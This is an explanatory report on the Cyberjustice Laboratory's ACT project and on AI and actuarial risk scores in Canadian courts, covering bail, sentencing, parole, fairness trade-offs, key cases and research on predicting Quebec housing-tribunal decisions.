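# The Cyberjustice Laboratory and the ACT project on AI in courts, predictive justice and risk assessment

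## What are the Cyberjustice Laboratory and the ACT project?

The Cyberjustice Laboratory (Laboratoire de cyberjustice) is a research centre at the Université de Montréal. Its members study how digital technology changes courts, tribunals and dispute resolution, and they write software for use in these settings. Karim Benyekhlef, who has taught law at the university since 1989, founded the laboratory in 2010 and was still its director in October 2025. Fabien Gélinas, a specialist in dispute resolution at McGill University, is a cofounder, according to the biographies in the laboratory's *Roadmap Presentation*. The laboratory's main work on artificial intelligence (AI) has been a research partnership called Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies, or ACT (AJC in French), which began in 2018 and brought together about fifty researchers.

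The laboratory's software includes PARLe, a platform for online dispute resolution (negotiation, mediation or arbitration over the internet). Quebec's consumer protection agency has offered it to consumers and merchants since 2016. The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *For a more accessible and innovative justice system* reports 8,823 consumers referred, agreement in 70% of cases, a satisfaction rate of 91% and an average of about 22 days to settle a dispute. The laboratory also estimates that PARLe, its own product, is twelve times more cost-efficient than traditional mediation. These figures concern online mediation and are not evidence about AI.

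### From online courts to AI

ACT grew out of an earlier project, Towards Cyberjustice, which ran from 2011 to 2018. Benyekhlef's *Introduction* to a collection of that project's research defines cyberjustice as the use of information technology to resolve disputes, in or out of court, and to digitally network everyone involved in a case. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a Canadian federal agency, funded the work of 36 researchers from twenty universities. They hypothesized that technology could improve existing procedure and also change the conventional structure of a trial.

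Part of the research examined why many large computer projects for the courts had failed. Governments had been launching such projects since the late 1990s, including Ontario's Integrated Justice Project of 1996. Benyekhlef attributes the failures to top-down planning, excessive ambition and systems so complex that judges, lawyers and clerks would not learn them. The researchers therefore worked with justice ministries and bar associations from the start of a project, and ACT kept this arrangement.

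Towards the end of the project, the laboratory turned to AI. Benyekhlef listed tools that it planned to study or build, including programs to predict a lawsuit's prospects, suggest a settlement or evaluate damages. He also thought it possible to automate some well-defined decisions in the short term, such as objections over unemployment insurance or the approval of a mediation agreement. The same chapter ends with a warning against "techno-utopianism", so the caution in ACT's later work predates ACT.

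### The design of ACT

The ACT project's planned resources were $2.5 million from SSHRC and $4.3 million from its partners, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's launch announcement, *Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies and AI*. The University of Ottawa, itself a partner, gives the same sums. The partners included the federal and Quebec justice ministries, the Quebec bar, Community Legal Education Ontario, Microsoft and several law firms, according to *Université de Montréal AI initiative seeks to improve access to justice* (Millan, 2020). So some of the organisations that use or sell legal technology were helping to support research on it.

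ACT launched with 45 researchers and 42 partners. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's later presentation of the project lists 52 researchers and 45 partners, and its 2025 conference pages list 44 partners. Three working groups shared 16 subprojects. One subproject was to analyse tools said to predict trial outcomes, and another was to list the AI in use or under development at police forces, administrative bodies and tax authorities. Others dealt with debt recovery through smart contracts (agreements that a computer program carries out) and with help for people who go to court without a lawyer.

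The plan allowed six years for four stages:

1. an inventory of cases in which AI already serves justice;
2. an evaluation of the effects on the autonomy of the people involved;
3. best practices to protect the interests of the parties;
4. a governance framework for the fair use of AI in justice.

### The basic terms

Four terms recur in this research. The examples in the table are invented, and deliberately ordinary.

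| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive justice | The use of algorithms to forecast a judicial decision, or to inform or replace the person who makes it | Before ruling on a small claim, a judge opens a program that proposes a sum for damages |
| Litigation analytics | Software that searches past judgments for patterns in order to estimate how a new case will end | A lawyer enters a dismissed employee's age, job and years of service, and gets an estimate of the likely award |
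| Actuarial tool | A scoring instrument that estimates a person's risk from the recorded outcomes of people with similar traits | An insurer sets a new driver's premium from the accident records of other new drivers |
| Automated decision system | In Canadian federal policy, technology that informs or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker | A benefits office runs each claim through a program that approves it or flags it for an officer |

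Litigation analytics uses past cases to estimate what a court will do. Actuarial tools in criminal justice also use past cases, but to estimate what a person will do, such as whether someone on parole will commit another offence. The result is a risk score, which is either a number or a label such as "low" or "high". An actuarial tool does not have to use AI, since an officer can add up the points on a paper form. The federal definition of an automated decision system includes software that only advises an official, even if the official signs the decision.

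### Why a project to promote AI also criticised it

The "autonomy" in ACT's name refers to people's "ability to understand the law and enforce it". The project's founders had watched companies bring out chatbots, outcome predictors and online dispute platforms, and hypothesized that such tools increase this ability. There was a need for such help. Benyekhlef cites research in which about 65% of Canadians were uncertain of their rights, did not know how to handle a legal problem, feared the process, or thought that nothing could be done or that it would cost too much. Only 17% of Quebecers believed that everyone could afford to go to court.

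The laboratory built JusticeBot, a tool that gives the public legal information, for people like a tenant with a broken heater. She may not know whether the law entitles her to a lower rent, which tribunal to apply to, or how much she could realistically get, and a lawyer's fee could easily exceed that amount. A program that answers these questions from earlier decisions would let her choose between negotiating, filing a claim and dropping the matter.

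The hypothesis depends on whether the tool is right and on who uses it. In his interview with Millan, Benyekhlef gave a cautionary example from Michigan. The state accused more than 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud based on a program's results, and it seized nearly US$100 million from tax refunds and wages, according to the plaintiffs in a 2017 class action. The state's auditor general found 93% of the charges spurious. Because the agency had the software and claimants had to clear their own names, automation reduced the claimants' autonomy.

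Benyekhlef concluded from this that developers must review their tools and build in protections for fundamental rights before anyone relies on them, because the public will reject even useful systems if badly designed ones do visible harm. On this view, criticism is part of promoting AI. "We cannot play the sorcerer's apprentice," he told Millan. Gélinas raised a problem that better testing alone would not solve. Researchers did not fully understand how AI tools produce their results, which made it hard to connect those results with legal reasoning and the role of the judge.

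The ACT project's stated goal was to put AI at the service of justice, and its mid-term conference in October 2022 included a panel on the negative effects of legal AI on marginalised communities. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Summary of the ACT Partnership Mid-Term Conference* (2022) says the panel "demonstrated" that these tools can hurt vulnerable groups more than others. That is a strong word for a panel discussion, and the summary gives no data.

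ACT had less to offer on measuring whether AI does increase autonomy. In *Cadre d'évaluation pour l'implémentation et l'efficacité de l'IA*, a working paper from the subproject on evaluation, De Cler and Lechevalier took litigation analytics as their case study. They found that the professionals they interviewed were interested in evaluation but had no tools, methods or procedures for it. They add that existing evaluations of legal tools look mainly at efficiency and seldom at the quality of the results. They used the interviews to propose their own indicators. These are useful groundwork, but the paper, labelled a "rapport d'étape" (progress report), does not yet test whether AI increases autonomy.

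### What ACT produced, and whether it has ended

The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Annexe bibliographique*, the bibliographic annex to ACT's mid-term report, counts 610 research products. Of these, 201 are presentations, and some have only a loose connection with AI, such as meetings on how long court cases take. The total shows how active the researchers were, but it doesn't show which of the planned outputs exist.

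The Cyberjustice Laboratory's publication lists include a 2018 survey of AI tools that help citizens prevent disputes, a 2019 inventory of American uses of A2J Author (software for building guided legal forms), and an 85-page working paper by Sylvain Longhais (2021) on data from an inventory of algorithmic tools in public administrations. Inventories like these go out of date quickly. Amy Salyzyn, a University of Ottawa law professor who led one of the subprojects, told Millan that a list she had once tried to make of the legal apps Canadians use "was outdated the next week".

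The label "publication à venir" (to be published) in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's lists can be out of date. It still appears next to an article by Jena McGill and Salyzyn on the statistical analysis of judges' decisions, among other titles, although the Laboratory reported on its news page in August 2022 that the article had won an award as a published paper.

Only three of the twelve entries listed as best-practice guides are written pieces, and the other nine are talks or panels. All twelve are by Salyzyn, one of them with Florian Martin-Bariteau, also of the University of Ottawa. The written pieces are an online column on lawyers' technological competence, a book chapter on AI and legal ethics, and a text for a Canadian Bar Association committee. They address the duties of lawyers and offer little help to a court administrator who wants to buy or supervise an AI system. The working papers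 contain more practical advice. Alexandra Pasca (2021) wrote a 15-page guide to evaluation practices, and Karine Gentelet, Marie Zumstein and Lily-Cannelle Mathieu (2023) made recommendations on AI and access to justice for marginalised communities.

The governance framework is the least settled of the four. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Annual Conference* page, the October 2025 meeting would mark the conclusion of ACT's "Roadmap for Digital Transformation", but on 16 October Martin-Bariteau presented a first draft, *Towards a Digital Justice*. It covers access to court data, the digital tools that litigants and lawyers use, online dispute resolution and the digitalisation of courts. It closes with the principles that change should rest on evidence, be led by the judiciary, affirm rights and serve the needs of users.

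His colleagues found gaps in the report. Jacquelyn Burkell of the University of Western Ontario stressed that people need training before they can supervise these systems. Jane Bailey, a law professor at Ottawa, objected that technology companies dominate the Canadian debate while the public has little say, and she pointed to AI's environmental costs and hidden labour. Gélinas thought the Canadian focus was somewhat limiting but necessary to keep the text manageable, and noted that ChatGPT had changed expectations of the earlier research. Benyekhlef called the report a work in progress and wanted it to be used. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's account of the session, last updated in December 2025, still describes the report as a draft.

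According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Call for Applications* (2025), the October conference "marks the end of the ACT partnership", more than a year after the planned six years ran out. The end of the partnership does not mean that the plan was completed. The laboratory's conference programme, *Programmation et conférenciers*, lists a panel titled "What did we miss?" and an opening lecture by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt on whether people can contest decisions that involve AI.

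### Whose views the publications express

ACT's publications consist of legal analyses, reviews of other people's studies, inventories, interview studies and software, and they support different kinds of claims. The legal analyses are arguments about what the law requires. The reviews include a 60-page survey by Pauline Langlois and Ryad Titah (2023) of the ethical issues in cyberjustice research. The software includes Symboleo, a language for specifying and checking legal contracts.

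A text listed by the project does not necessarily represent the Cyberjustice Laboratory's position. The inventories page includes *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), a human rights analysis of algorithmic policing from the University of Toronto, and another institute's annual report. The laboratory's directory of ACT researchers includes people at universities in Finland, Italy and Japan, who publish under their own names. The laboratory's list of reports includes some that name the laboratory as author, such as *A Tale of Cyberjustice* (2019), a 138-page report on technology in the Canadian justice system, and others that name individuals. A 2023 response to Quebec's privacy regulator on consent has four authors, including Benyekhlef.

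The same care applies to the 2022 report on Canada that Benyekhlef wrote with Gabriel Lefebvre for a congress of the International Association of Penal Law. It covers predictive policing, predictive justice and the law of evidence. The report carries weight within the laboratory because Benyekhlef is its director, but much of the material on risk scores comes from other researchers, who deserve the credit and bear the responsibility for their findings.

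## Should courts use risk scores to decide bail, sentences and parole?

Risk scores are an established part of Canadian criminal justice, and most of them do not use AI. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre (2022), in *Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice*, found that actuarial tools are used throughout criminal procedure. The Ontario Provincial Police created ODARA, a tool for domestic violence cases, and tried it in bail decisions. Sentencing judges sometimes see scores from Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, uses a points scale to review prisoners' security levels, and parole board members consult actuarial assessments.

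The authors found no notable use of AI in criminal or correctional decisions, although several people had proposed it. A lawyer and an engineer in Ontario developed SmartBail, machine-learning software meant to help judges assess people awaiting bail. By 2022 its web address led to a shoe shop's website. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan were working on a machine-learning replacement for the LSI-OR, a questionnaire on prisoners' risks and needs. Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General said in 2018 that it was considering an algorithm for bail, but a year later it would not confirm that it still was.

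The position had changed little by April 2025, when *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025) reported that Canadian criminal justice did not use AI risk tools. D'Andrea and Christian were certain that someone would consider using them. Their paper was part of a project that ended with the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October. The report's executive summary, quoted in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026), states that no Canadian government has yet enacted rules on AI in policing or the criminal courts.

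CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that Crown prosecutors in Canada may use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for memos and research, and that courts use AI for transcripts, legal research and help with writing judgments. The article does not list risk scores among the Canadian uses.

The line between actuarial and AI tools is less firm than these accounts suggest. The Partnership on AI, in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, prefers a broad definition of AI that includes any automation of human analysis and decisions. It notes that most American tools use simple machine learning. Most of the problems described below also arise with paper forms.

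### How a score is built

The makers of an actuarial tool use the files of people released in the past to see who was charged or convicted again within a set period. They assign points to each trait that was more common among those people, such as a long criminal record. An officer adds up the points for a new person. With machine learning, software calculates these weights. The Saskatchewan researchers considered a naive Bayes classifier, which starts from the overall rate of reoffending and adjusts it up or down for each answer on the form.

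COMPAS, the best-known American tool, comes from the company Northpointe. It gives a score from 1 (low risk) to 10 (high risk), based on a questionnaire about criminal involvement, relationships and lifestyle, personality and attitudes, family, and social exclusion, as Merbouh (2022) explains in *Utilisation des algorithmes de prédictions dans le contexte de la justice criminelle*.

The files record what the police and courts detected, which is not the same as what people did. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have longer records for the same conduct, and a tool built on those records will rate these residents as riskier.

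Predictive policing could make this worse. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre define it as statistical processing that suggests places, times or people at risk, and they object to the marketing claim that software can foresee crime. They trace Canadian interest in it to a broader move towards prevention since the 1990s, which police budget cuts and the attacks of 11 September 2001 reinforced. They fear that prevention brings innocent but socially vulnerable people to the attention of the police. They also suggest that a judge could reduce an offender's sentence if an algorithm contributed to discriminatory police conduct, because the Supreme Court in *R. v. Nasogaluak* (2010) allowed judges to consider state misconduct.

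Someone also has to decide where "high risk" begins, which cannot be determined from the data alone. Suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 20% chance of reoffending. Of every five people exactly at that threshold, one would reoffend and four would not, so the court accepts four unnecessary detentions to prevent one offence. At a 50% threshold, it accepts one unnecessary detention for each offence prevented. Choosing the threshold means deciding how much liberty to give up for how much safety, and in practice the tool's developer may make that decision. Drawing on the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Benyekhlef and Lefebvre point out that developers may make such choices without knowing it.

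### Why a score can be equally accurate and still unequal

In an invented example, a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 people: 45 reoffend, 30 do not | 25 people: 15 reoffend, 10 do not |
| Low score | 25 people: 5 reoffend, 20 do not | 75 people: 15 reoffend, 60 do not |
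| Non-reoffenders who got a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders who got a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A judge can read a "high" label the same way for both groups. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are about four times as likely to get that label as those in group B. The tool also misses half of group B's reoffenders and only a tenth of group A's.

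The cause is the difference in the overall rate of reoffending, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Let *r* be that rate, *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders who get a low score. The share of non-reoffenders who get a high score is then:

*r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, and for group B 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%. If *v* is the same in both groups and *r* differs, the groups cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error unless the tool makes no mistakes among its high scorers or gives no reoffender a high score. A developer could equalise one of the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same score would get different labels because of their group.

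### What studies of the tools have found

The dispute over COMPAS follows this pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had received a medium or high score. Merbouh also reports ProPublica's finding that only 20% of those flagged as likely to commit a violent crime did so. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Both sides can be right because they measured different things. The 20% figure is a separate weakness, and a more serious one for a court that wants to detain someone as dangerous.

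The LSI family of questionnaires has a mixed record. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite an American study by Kevin Whiteacre (2006), who found that the LSI-R misclassified Black people more consistently than white or Hispanic people. A Canadian study by Stephen Wormith and colleagues (2014) found that a related tool, the LS/CMI, predicted reoffending well for Indigenous offenders too, though differences in the results led to a call for caution. Bronwen Perley-Robertson and colleagues (2018) studied static factors, such as past convictions, which a prisoner cannot change. According to Benyekhlef and Lefebvre's summary, these factors tend to exaggerate Indigenous prisoners' risk and may predict less well for them.

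These results are compatible, because a tool may rank Indigenous prisoners in roughly the right order of risk and still score all of them too high. The ranking matters when a prison has few places on a treatment programme, but if a fixed score sends someone to maximum security, inflated scores could put too many Indigenous prisoners there. None of the Canadian studies covers an AI tool, because nobody had deployed one.

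### What the Supreme Court required in Ewert

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in federal prison, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he won his claim under the statute that governs federal prisons but lost his constitutional claims.

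The statute requires the Correctional Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate, up to date and complete. The Court held that this covers a tool's results as well as the facts in a file. As Benyekhlef and Lefebvre explain, a tool must therefore have a strong capacity to predict risk. The Correctional Service had breached its duty because it had known for years of credible concerns about cultural bias in its tools and had not acted on them. To keep using the tools, it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for that group.

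The discrimination claim under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms failed for lack of proof. Ewert had shown that the tools might be biased, but not that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, or that prisoners faced harsher conditions or lost chances of rehabilitation as a result. The two claims differ largely in who has to do the research, since the statute requires the prison service to check its tools, while the Charter requires the prisoner to prove the harm, usually without the data. In earlier work with S. du Perron, Benyekhlef called this burden a major obstacle to equality, and secrecy about how a program works makes the harm even harder to prove.

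Evidence like ProPublica's may not support a discrimination claim in Canada, although Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also cite the view that it would. In the invented example, 60% of high scorers reoffend in each group, so the tool does not overestimate group A's risk. A claimant would have to persuade a court that an unequal share of wrong labels is discriminatory in itself, and the court in *Ewert* did not decide that.

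### Sentencing

The weight a risk score deserves depends on what the decision-maker must decide under the law. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre therefore treat sentencing, prison and parole, bail, and peace bonds separately, to put the importance of predictions into perspective.

Risk scores are least suited to sentencing. Under the Criminal Code, a sentence must be proportionate to the gravity of the offence and the offender's degree of responsibility. Risk is relevant because protecting the public is one purpose of a sentence, but it cannot justify a punishment greater than the person deserves. The judge must also sentence the individual in court, while a score describes how people with similar answers on the assessment behaved.

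Some facts raise a risk score but also support a lighter sentence. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, yet judges commonly treat it as a reason for leniency. Poverty and a disrupted childhood can also raise the score while reducing blame. The conflict is sharpest for Indigenous offenders, because the Criminal Code directs judges to pay particular attention to their circumstances. Unemployment, addiction or family breakdown may support a lighter sentence and also add points on a risk form. A judge who reads only the total score cannot see that mitigating facts have raised it.

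The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the score rested on group data and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It required written warnings about the tool's limits and held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It seems hard to check whether judges follow this rule, because they can give other reasons for a sentence that the score influenced.

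Canadian courts would also have to decide what kind of evidence a score is. D'Andrea and Christian ask whether it counts as an expert opinion, whether a program can qualify as an expert, and whether a prosecutor could offer a high score as an aggravating factor. The last use would be difficult because the prosecution must prove a disputed aggravating fact beyond a reasonable doubt. A score can show that someone belongs to a group in which 60% reoffend, but that is weak evidence of whether this particular person will.

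### Prison security and parole

Prediction has a firmer legal basis after sentencing. The parole board has to decide whether a prisoner would present an undue risk to society if released, so a forecast addresses the legal question. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre expect that a future AI tool could help set a prisoner's security level or inform parole decisions. It could also help the Correctional Service choose which prisoners to refer to the board for detention beyond their normal release date.

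Their main concern here is the quality of the information. The Correctional Service collects a prisoner's social, economic and criminal history, including any youth record, and may share it with the parole board, the police and provincial authorities. An error in the file can therefore affect one decision after another. The authors want a stricter duty of accuracy for AI tools than the present statute imposes.

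Static factors, such as a criminal record, cause a further problem. A prisoner who has finished every programme still has the same record, so a tool that relies heavily on it will barely lower the score. A high score can also lead to stricter custody and fewer programmes, which leaves the prisoner with less progress to show the parole board. Tools that include dynamic factors, such as progress in treatment, avoid some of this, but they cost more to run because staff must regularly reassess prisoners.

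### Bail

At bail the court also has to consider what the accused might do if released, since it may detain them to make sure they attend court or to protect the public. But the accused has not been convicted, and the Charter guarantees the presumption of innocence and the right not to be denied reasonable bail without just cause. In 2019 Parliament added a principle of restraint to the Criminal Code, which requires courts to favour release at the earliest reasonable opportunity and on the least onerous conditions.

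Wrongly labelling someone high risk does the most damage at the bail stage. An innocent person held in jail until trial may lose a job or a home, or plead guilty to get out. The Partnership on AI found serious shortcomings in American risk assessment tools and considered them most pressing in pretrial detention.

Some tools come with a release matrix, a grid that assigns a package of recommended conditions to each score. D'Andrea and Christian question whether this is compatible with Canadian bail law, under which a court is supposed to start with the lightest form of release and have a reason for each added restriction. They also ask whether the defence could realistically get an explanation of the algorithm in time for a bail hearing, and how the tools would affect the judge's duty to give reasons, since a high score alone does not explain why a particular accused must stay in jail.

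### Peace bonds

A peace bond is a court order that requires a person to keep the peace and obey conditions, such as staying away from a former partner. A judge can impose one without finding that the person has committed a crime, as long as someone has reasonable grounds to fear that the person will cause harm. Breaking the conditions is a criminal offence.

These hearings are almost entirely about risk. There is no offence to measure the order against, so a score could easily become the main evidence. A tool like ODARA might be useful if it made a judge take repeated threats seriously. But it would be troubling if people with no convictions were put under court conditions mainly because they resembled people who had been violent. The law requires reasonable grounds to fear this particular person, and those grounds should come from what the person has said or done.

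### Are judges any better at predicting?

One reply to these objections is that judges already predict risk, and nobody can inspect their error rate. An experienced judge may share the biases in police files and add others. American reformers promoted risk tools for this reason, hoping to reduce racism in decisions by police, prosecutors and judges, according to Law Times' *Technology's development needs to include broad involvement by stakeholders, says report*. The article concludes that the technology largely reinforced the problems it was supposed to solve.

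In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. They estimated that a machine-learning ranking could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more missed dates. These estimates came from a simulation that assumed judges would follow the ranking. They suggest that judges were releasing some high-risk defendants and jailing many low-risk ones.

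Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite the study among the criticisms of COMPAS. The volunteers were about as accurate as COMPAS, at roughly two cases in three, and so was a formula that used only age and number of past convictions. That accuracy is poor for an expensive commercial product, and unimpressive for human judgment too. The result also weakens the case for opaque software, because a two-factor formula that everyone in court can check appears to be about as accurate.

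The reply is strongest for bail and parole, where the law already requires a forecast. A court could reasonably use a simple, locally tested score there to check its own impression, especially to identify people it can safely release. The reply is much weaker for sentencing, because better prediction does not help a judge decide how much punishment someone deserves, and the conflict over youth and poverty would remain even if the tool were never wrong.

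### How people use the scores

The effect of a score also depends on how officials use it. COMPAS's designers intended it for decisions about pretrial release and treatment, with rehabilitation as the main aim, but some American judges use it to set sentences. In a master's thesis at HEC Montréal, Merbouh distinguished intended use from underuse and overuse, and sent a questionnaire to people who work in the justice system. For each kind of use, she tested eight possible explanations, including trust in the tool, trust in one's own judgment, mental workload and belief in retribution or rehabilitation.

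Only 32 people took part, and the data supported 3 of the 24 hypotheses. Merbouh plausibly attributes the low number to the small sample, but at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result in 24 tests. In a further analysis, she found that trust in the tool was among the factors most closely related to both proper use and underuse. The factors most closely related to overuse were workload, the expectations of others and trust in one's own judgment. A larger study would need to test these findings. The questionnaire data are also people's own accounts of their habits, and someone who relies too heavily on a score may not be aware of it.

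### The rules proposed in 2026

Ontario can still set rules before such tools arrive. When the province was preparing Bill 194, its law on AI in the public sector, the Law Commission warned that the bill did not cover police or courts. Courts could adopt automated bail and sentencing assessments without meeting its requirements, according to Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*. In its 2026 report, the Commission repeats the concern and asks the government to amend the resulting act or pass a companion law.

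The report followed consultations with more than 1,400 people and makes 29 recommendations. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's overview, these include mandatory risk categories for AI systems, impact assessments, continuous auditing, a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body. The proposed law would also adopt a precautionary principle and protect judicial independence. These rules would apply to AI in criminal justice generally, and the Commission takes no specific position in the overview on whether courts should use scores for bail or sentencing. The law's coverage will depend on how it defines AI. A narrow definition would leave out the paper-based tools that Canadian officials use now, including the kind at issue in *Ewert*.

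Some of the recommendations are meant to help people challenge a score. According to So, the Commission wants more money for Legal Aid Ontario to defend cases that involve AI evidence, and a centre of expertise there to train lawyers and support test cases. Ewert's constitutional claim failed for lack of evidence, and most people at a bail hearing have far less time and help than he had.

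## Can past judgments predict the right decision in a new case?

Lawyers have long tried to forecast what courts will do, and the hope of using statistics to do it is more than a century old. Zhu (2021), in *De l'intelligence au droit artificiel*, recalls that in 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". Companies now sell litigation analytics to make such forecasts. Alexis (2024), in *Justice prédictive, injustices (pré)visibles*, reports that the Canadian firm Blue J Legal predicts how courts would decide a tax dispute, but adds that most tax products of this kind are really advanced search platforms.

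In *Intelligence artificielle et justice* (2018), Benyekhlef and Jie Zhu used "predictive justice" narrowly, to mean predicting the possible result of a dispute. Whether software can do this is a separate question from whether a court or a litigant should be guided by the prediction. If judges had wrongly evicted tenants for years, software that accurately predicted their decisions would forecast another wrongful eviction.

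### Forecasting Quebec housing decisions

The laboratory's researchers tried to predict decisions of the Tribunal administratif du logement, Quebec's housing tribunal. In *Using Factors to Predict and Analyze Landlord-Tenant Decisions*, Westermann, Walker and colleagues (2019) labelled decisions with the facts of each case and trained a model to predict the outcome from them. The model had difficulty predicting the outcomes of new cases.

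Salaün, Langlais and Benyekhlef (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Knowledge for Judgment Prediction is no Panacea*, used a much larger set of 667,305 decisions from 2001 to 2018. They separated each verdict from the text before it and sorted the verdicts into 23 labels, such as eviction or termination of the lease. One decision could have several labels. They dropped decisions without a label or a relevant article of the Civil Code, then randomly assigned 60% of the remaining 544,857 to training the models, 20% to tuning and 20% to testing.

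The researchers wanted the models to work from the facts alone, so they deleted every paragraph that cited an article of law and kept at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the rest. Their baseline was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which made a yes-or-no prediction for each label from short strings of characters. They compared it with CamemBERT, a French language model that predates chatbots. In some versions, they also gave CamemBERT information about the articles the judge had cited.

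| Verdict | Share of test cases | Baseline | CamemBERT | CamemBERT with text of cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant must pay money | 92.7% | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Eviction | 57.7% | 94.8 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Request denied | 37.0% | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Tenant must pay the rent | 1.7% | 65.8 | 69.0 | 91.3 |
| Tribunal declines jurisdiction | 0.1% | 14.3 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Applicant must take some action | under 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
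| Every label correct | all cases | 58.6% | 63.9% | 66.7% |

The scores for single verdicts are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predicted labels that were right with the share of true labels the model found. The best version got every label right in 67.0% of decisions, about eight percentage points above the baseline.

The top row's score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "the defendant must pay" would score about 96. For eviction, always answering yes would score only about 73, so the models did find something useful in the text of those cases. The models failed on several rare outcomes. Salaün and colleagues concluded that such models, as they stood, would excel only at the most common verdicts and were not ready for legal reasoning in real cases.

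This also may not have been forecasting at all. The judge wrote the account of the facts after the hearing, having already decided whom to believe, whereas a landlord deciding whether to file a claim has only her own version. The cited articles reveal even more about the outcome. Article 1973 of the Civil Code, for example, allows a judge to order payment of the rent instead of ending the lease at once, so a judge who cites it may well be about to do that. This probably explains much of the jump from 69.0 to 91.3 in the table. And because the researchers split the decisions at random, a model could train on decisions from 2018 and then "predict" one from 2005. COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* similarly argues that much research on "legal judgment prediction" does not really tackle prediction.

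These scores are outdated. Current language models can process a whole case file, so results from a model limited to 128 tokens don't show what they can do. But the same test would also overstate a newer model's ability. A convincing test would give the model only documents that existed before the hearing, and would use judgments issued after the model was trained.

A French research summary on chance in judging, published by IERDJ (2022), raises a more basic doubt. It calls predictive justice dangerous, and also meaningless because there is nothing to predict. That goes too far for Quebec rent arrears, where outcomes clearly follow patterns, but it is more persuasive for matters of discretion, like the size of an award. If two judges would award different sums on the same file, the forecast should be a range, because a single figure would mislead anyone who relies on it.

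### Why a correlation is not a legal reason

In their 2022 report on Canada, Benyekhlef and Lefebvre argue that even if the forecasts became reliable, a criminal court should not treat the predictable decision as the just one. They borrow much of the argument from *Justice digitale* (2018), by the French magistrate Antoine Garapon and the philosopher Jean Lassègue. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur and on Angèle Christin, a sociologist who studied algorithms in American criminal courts.

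The software produces correlations, which Garapon and Lassègue describe as statistical kinships between numbers that nobody has to explain before using them. A legal decision, however, needs a reason that connects the facts to a rule. For example, software might find that tenants who pay by cheque lose their cases more often. That correlation could improve a forecast, but a judge could not end a lease because the tenant uses cheques. The Civil Code makes other facts relevant, such as how late the rent was.

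This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool. "The program predicted that I would evict you" doesn't give the tenant a reason for the eviction. The justification is also circular, because a forecast of what the judge will do doesn't show what the judge should do.

However, the objection that the machine gives no reasons needs rethinking for language models. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre wrote in April 2022 about software that gives a score or a probability. A language model can write a draft that names the article, applies it to the evidence and deals with the tenant's arguments. The parties can dispute this draft, and an appeal court can check it. The draft may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a human judge's written reasons may not reflect how the judge decided either. The objection now has to be about whether the reasons are sound and whether a judge who signs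 them has thought the case through.

### Counting precedents and choosing among them

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre next contrast counting past decisions with choosing among them. For Garapon and Lassègue, predictive software derives its norm from the mass of decisions and no longer from legal reasoning. Ricoeur held that a court cannot apply a rule to a case mechanically, because it must interpret both the facts and the law. It chooses between conflicting accounts of what happened, and between earlier readings of the law, which it tries to make consistent. Vendors promise to find "hidden patterns" in the case law, but finding patterns involves neither choice.

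Software that predicts decisions by counting past judgments can mispredict when the law changes. If 500 trial judgments apply a test and the Supreme Court then rejects it, that one ruling binds every trial judge, but the software would keep forecasting the old result until enough new judgments had accumulated. The housing study shows a related weakness, since its models did best at predicting what the tribunal orders most often.

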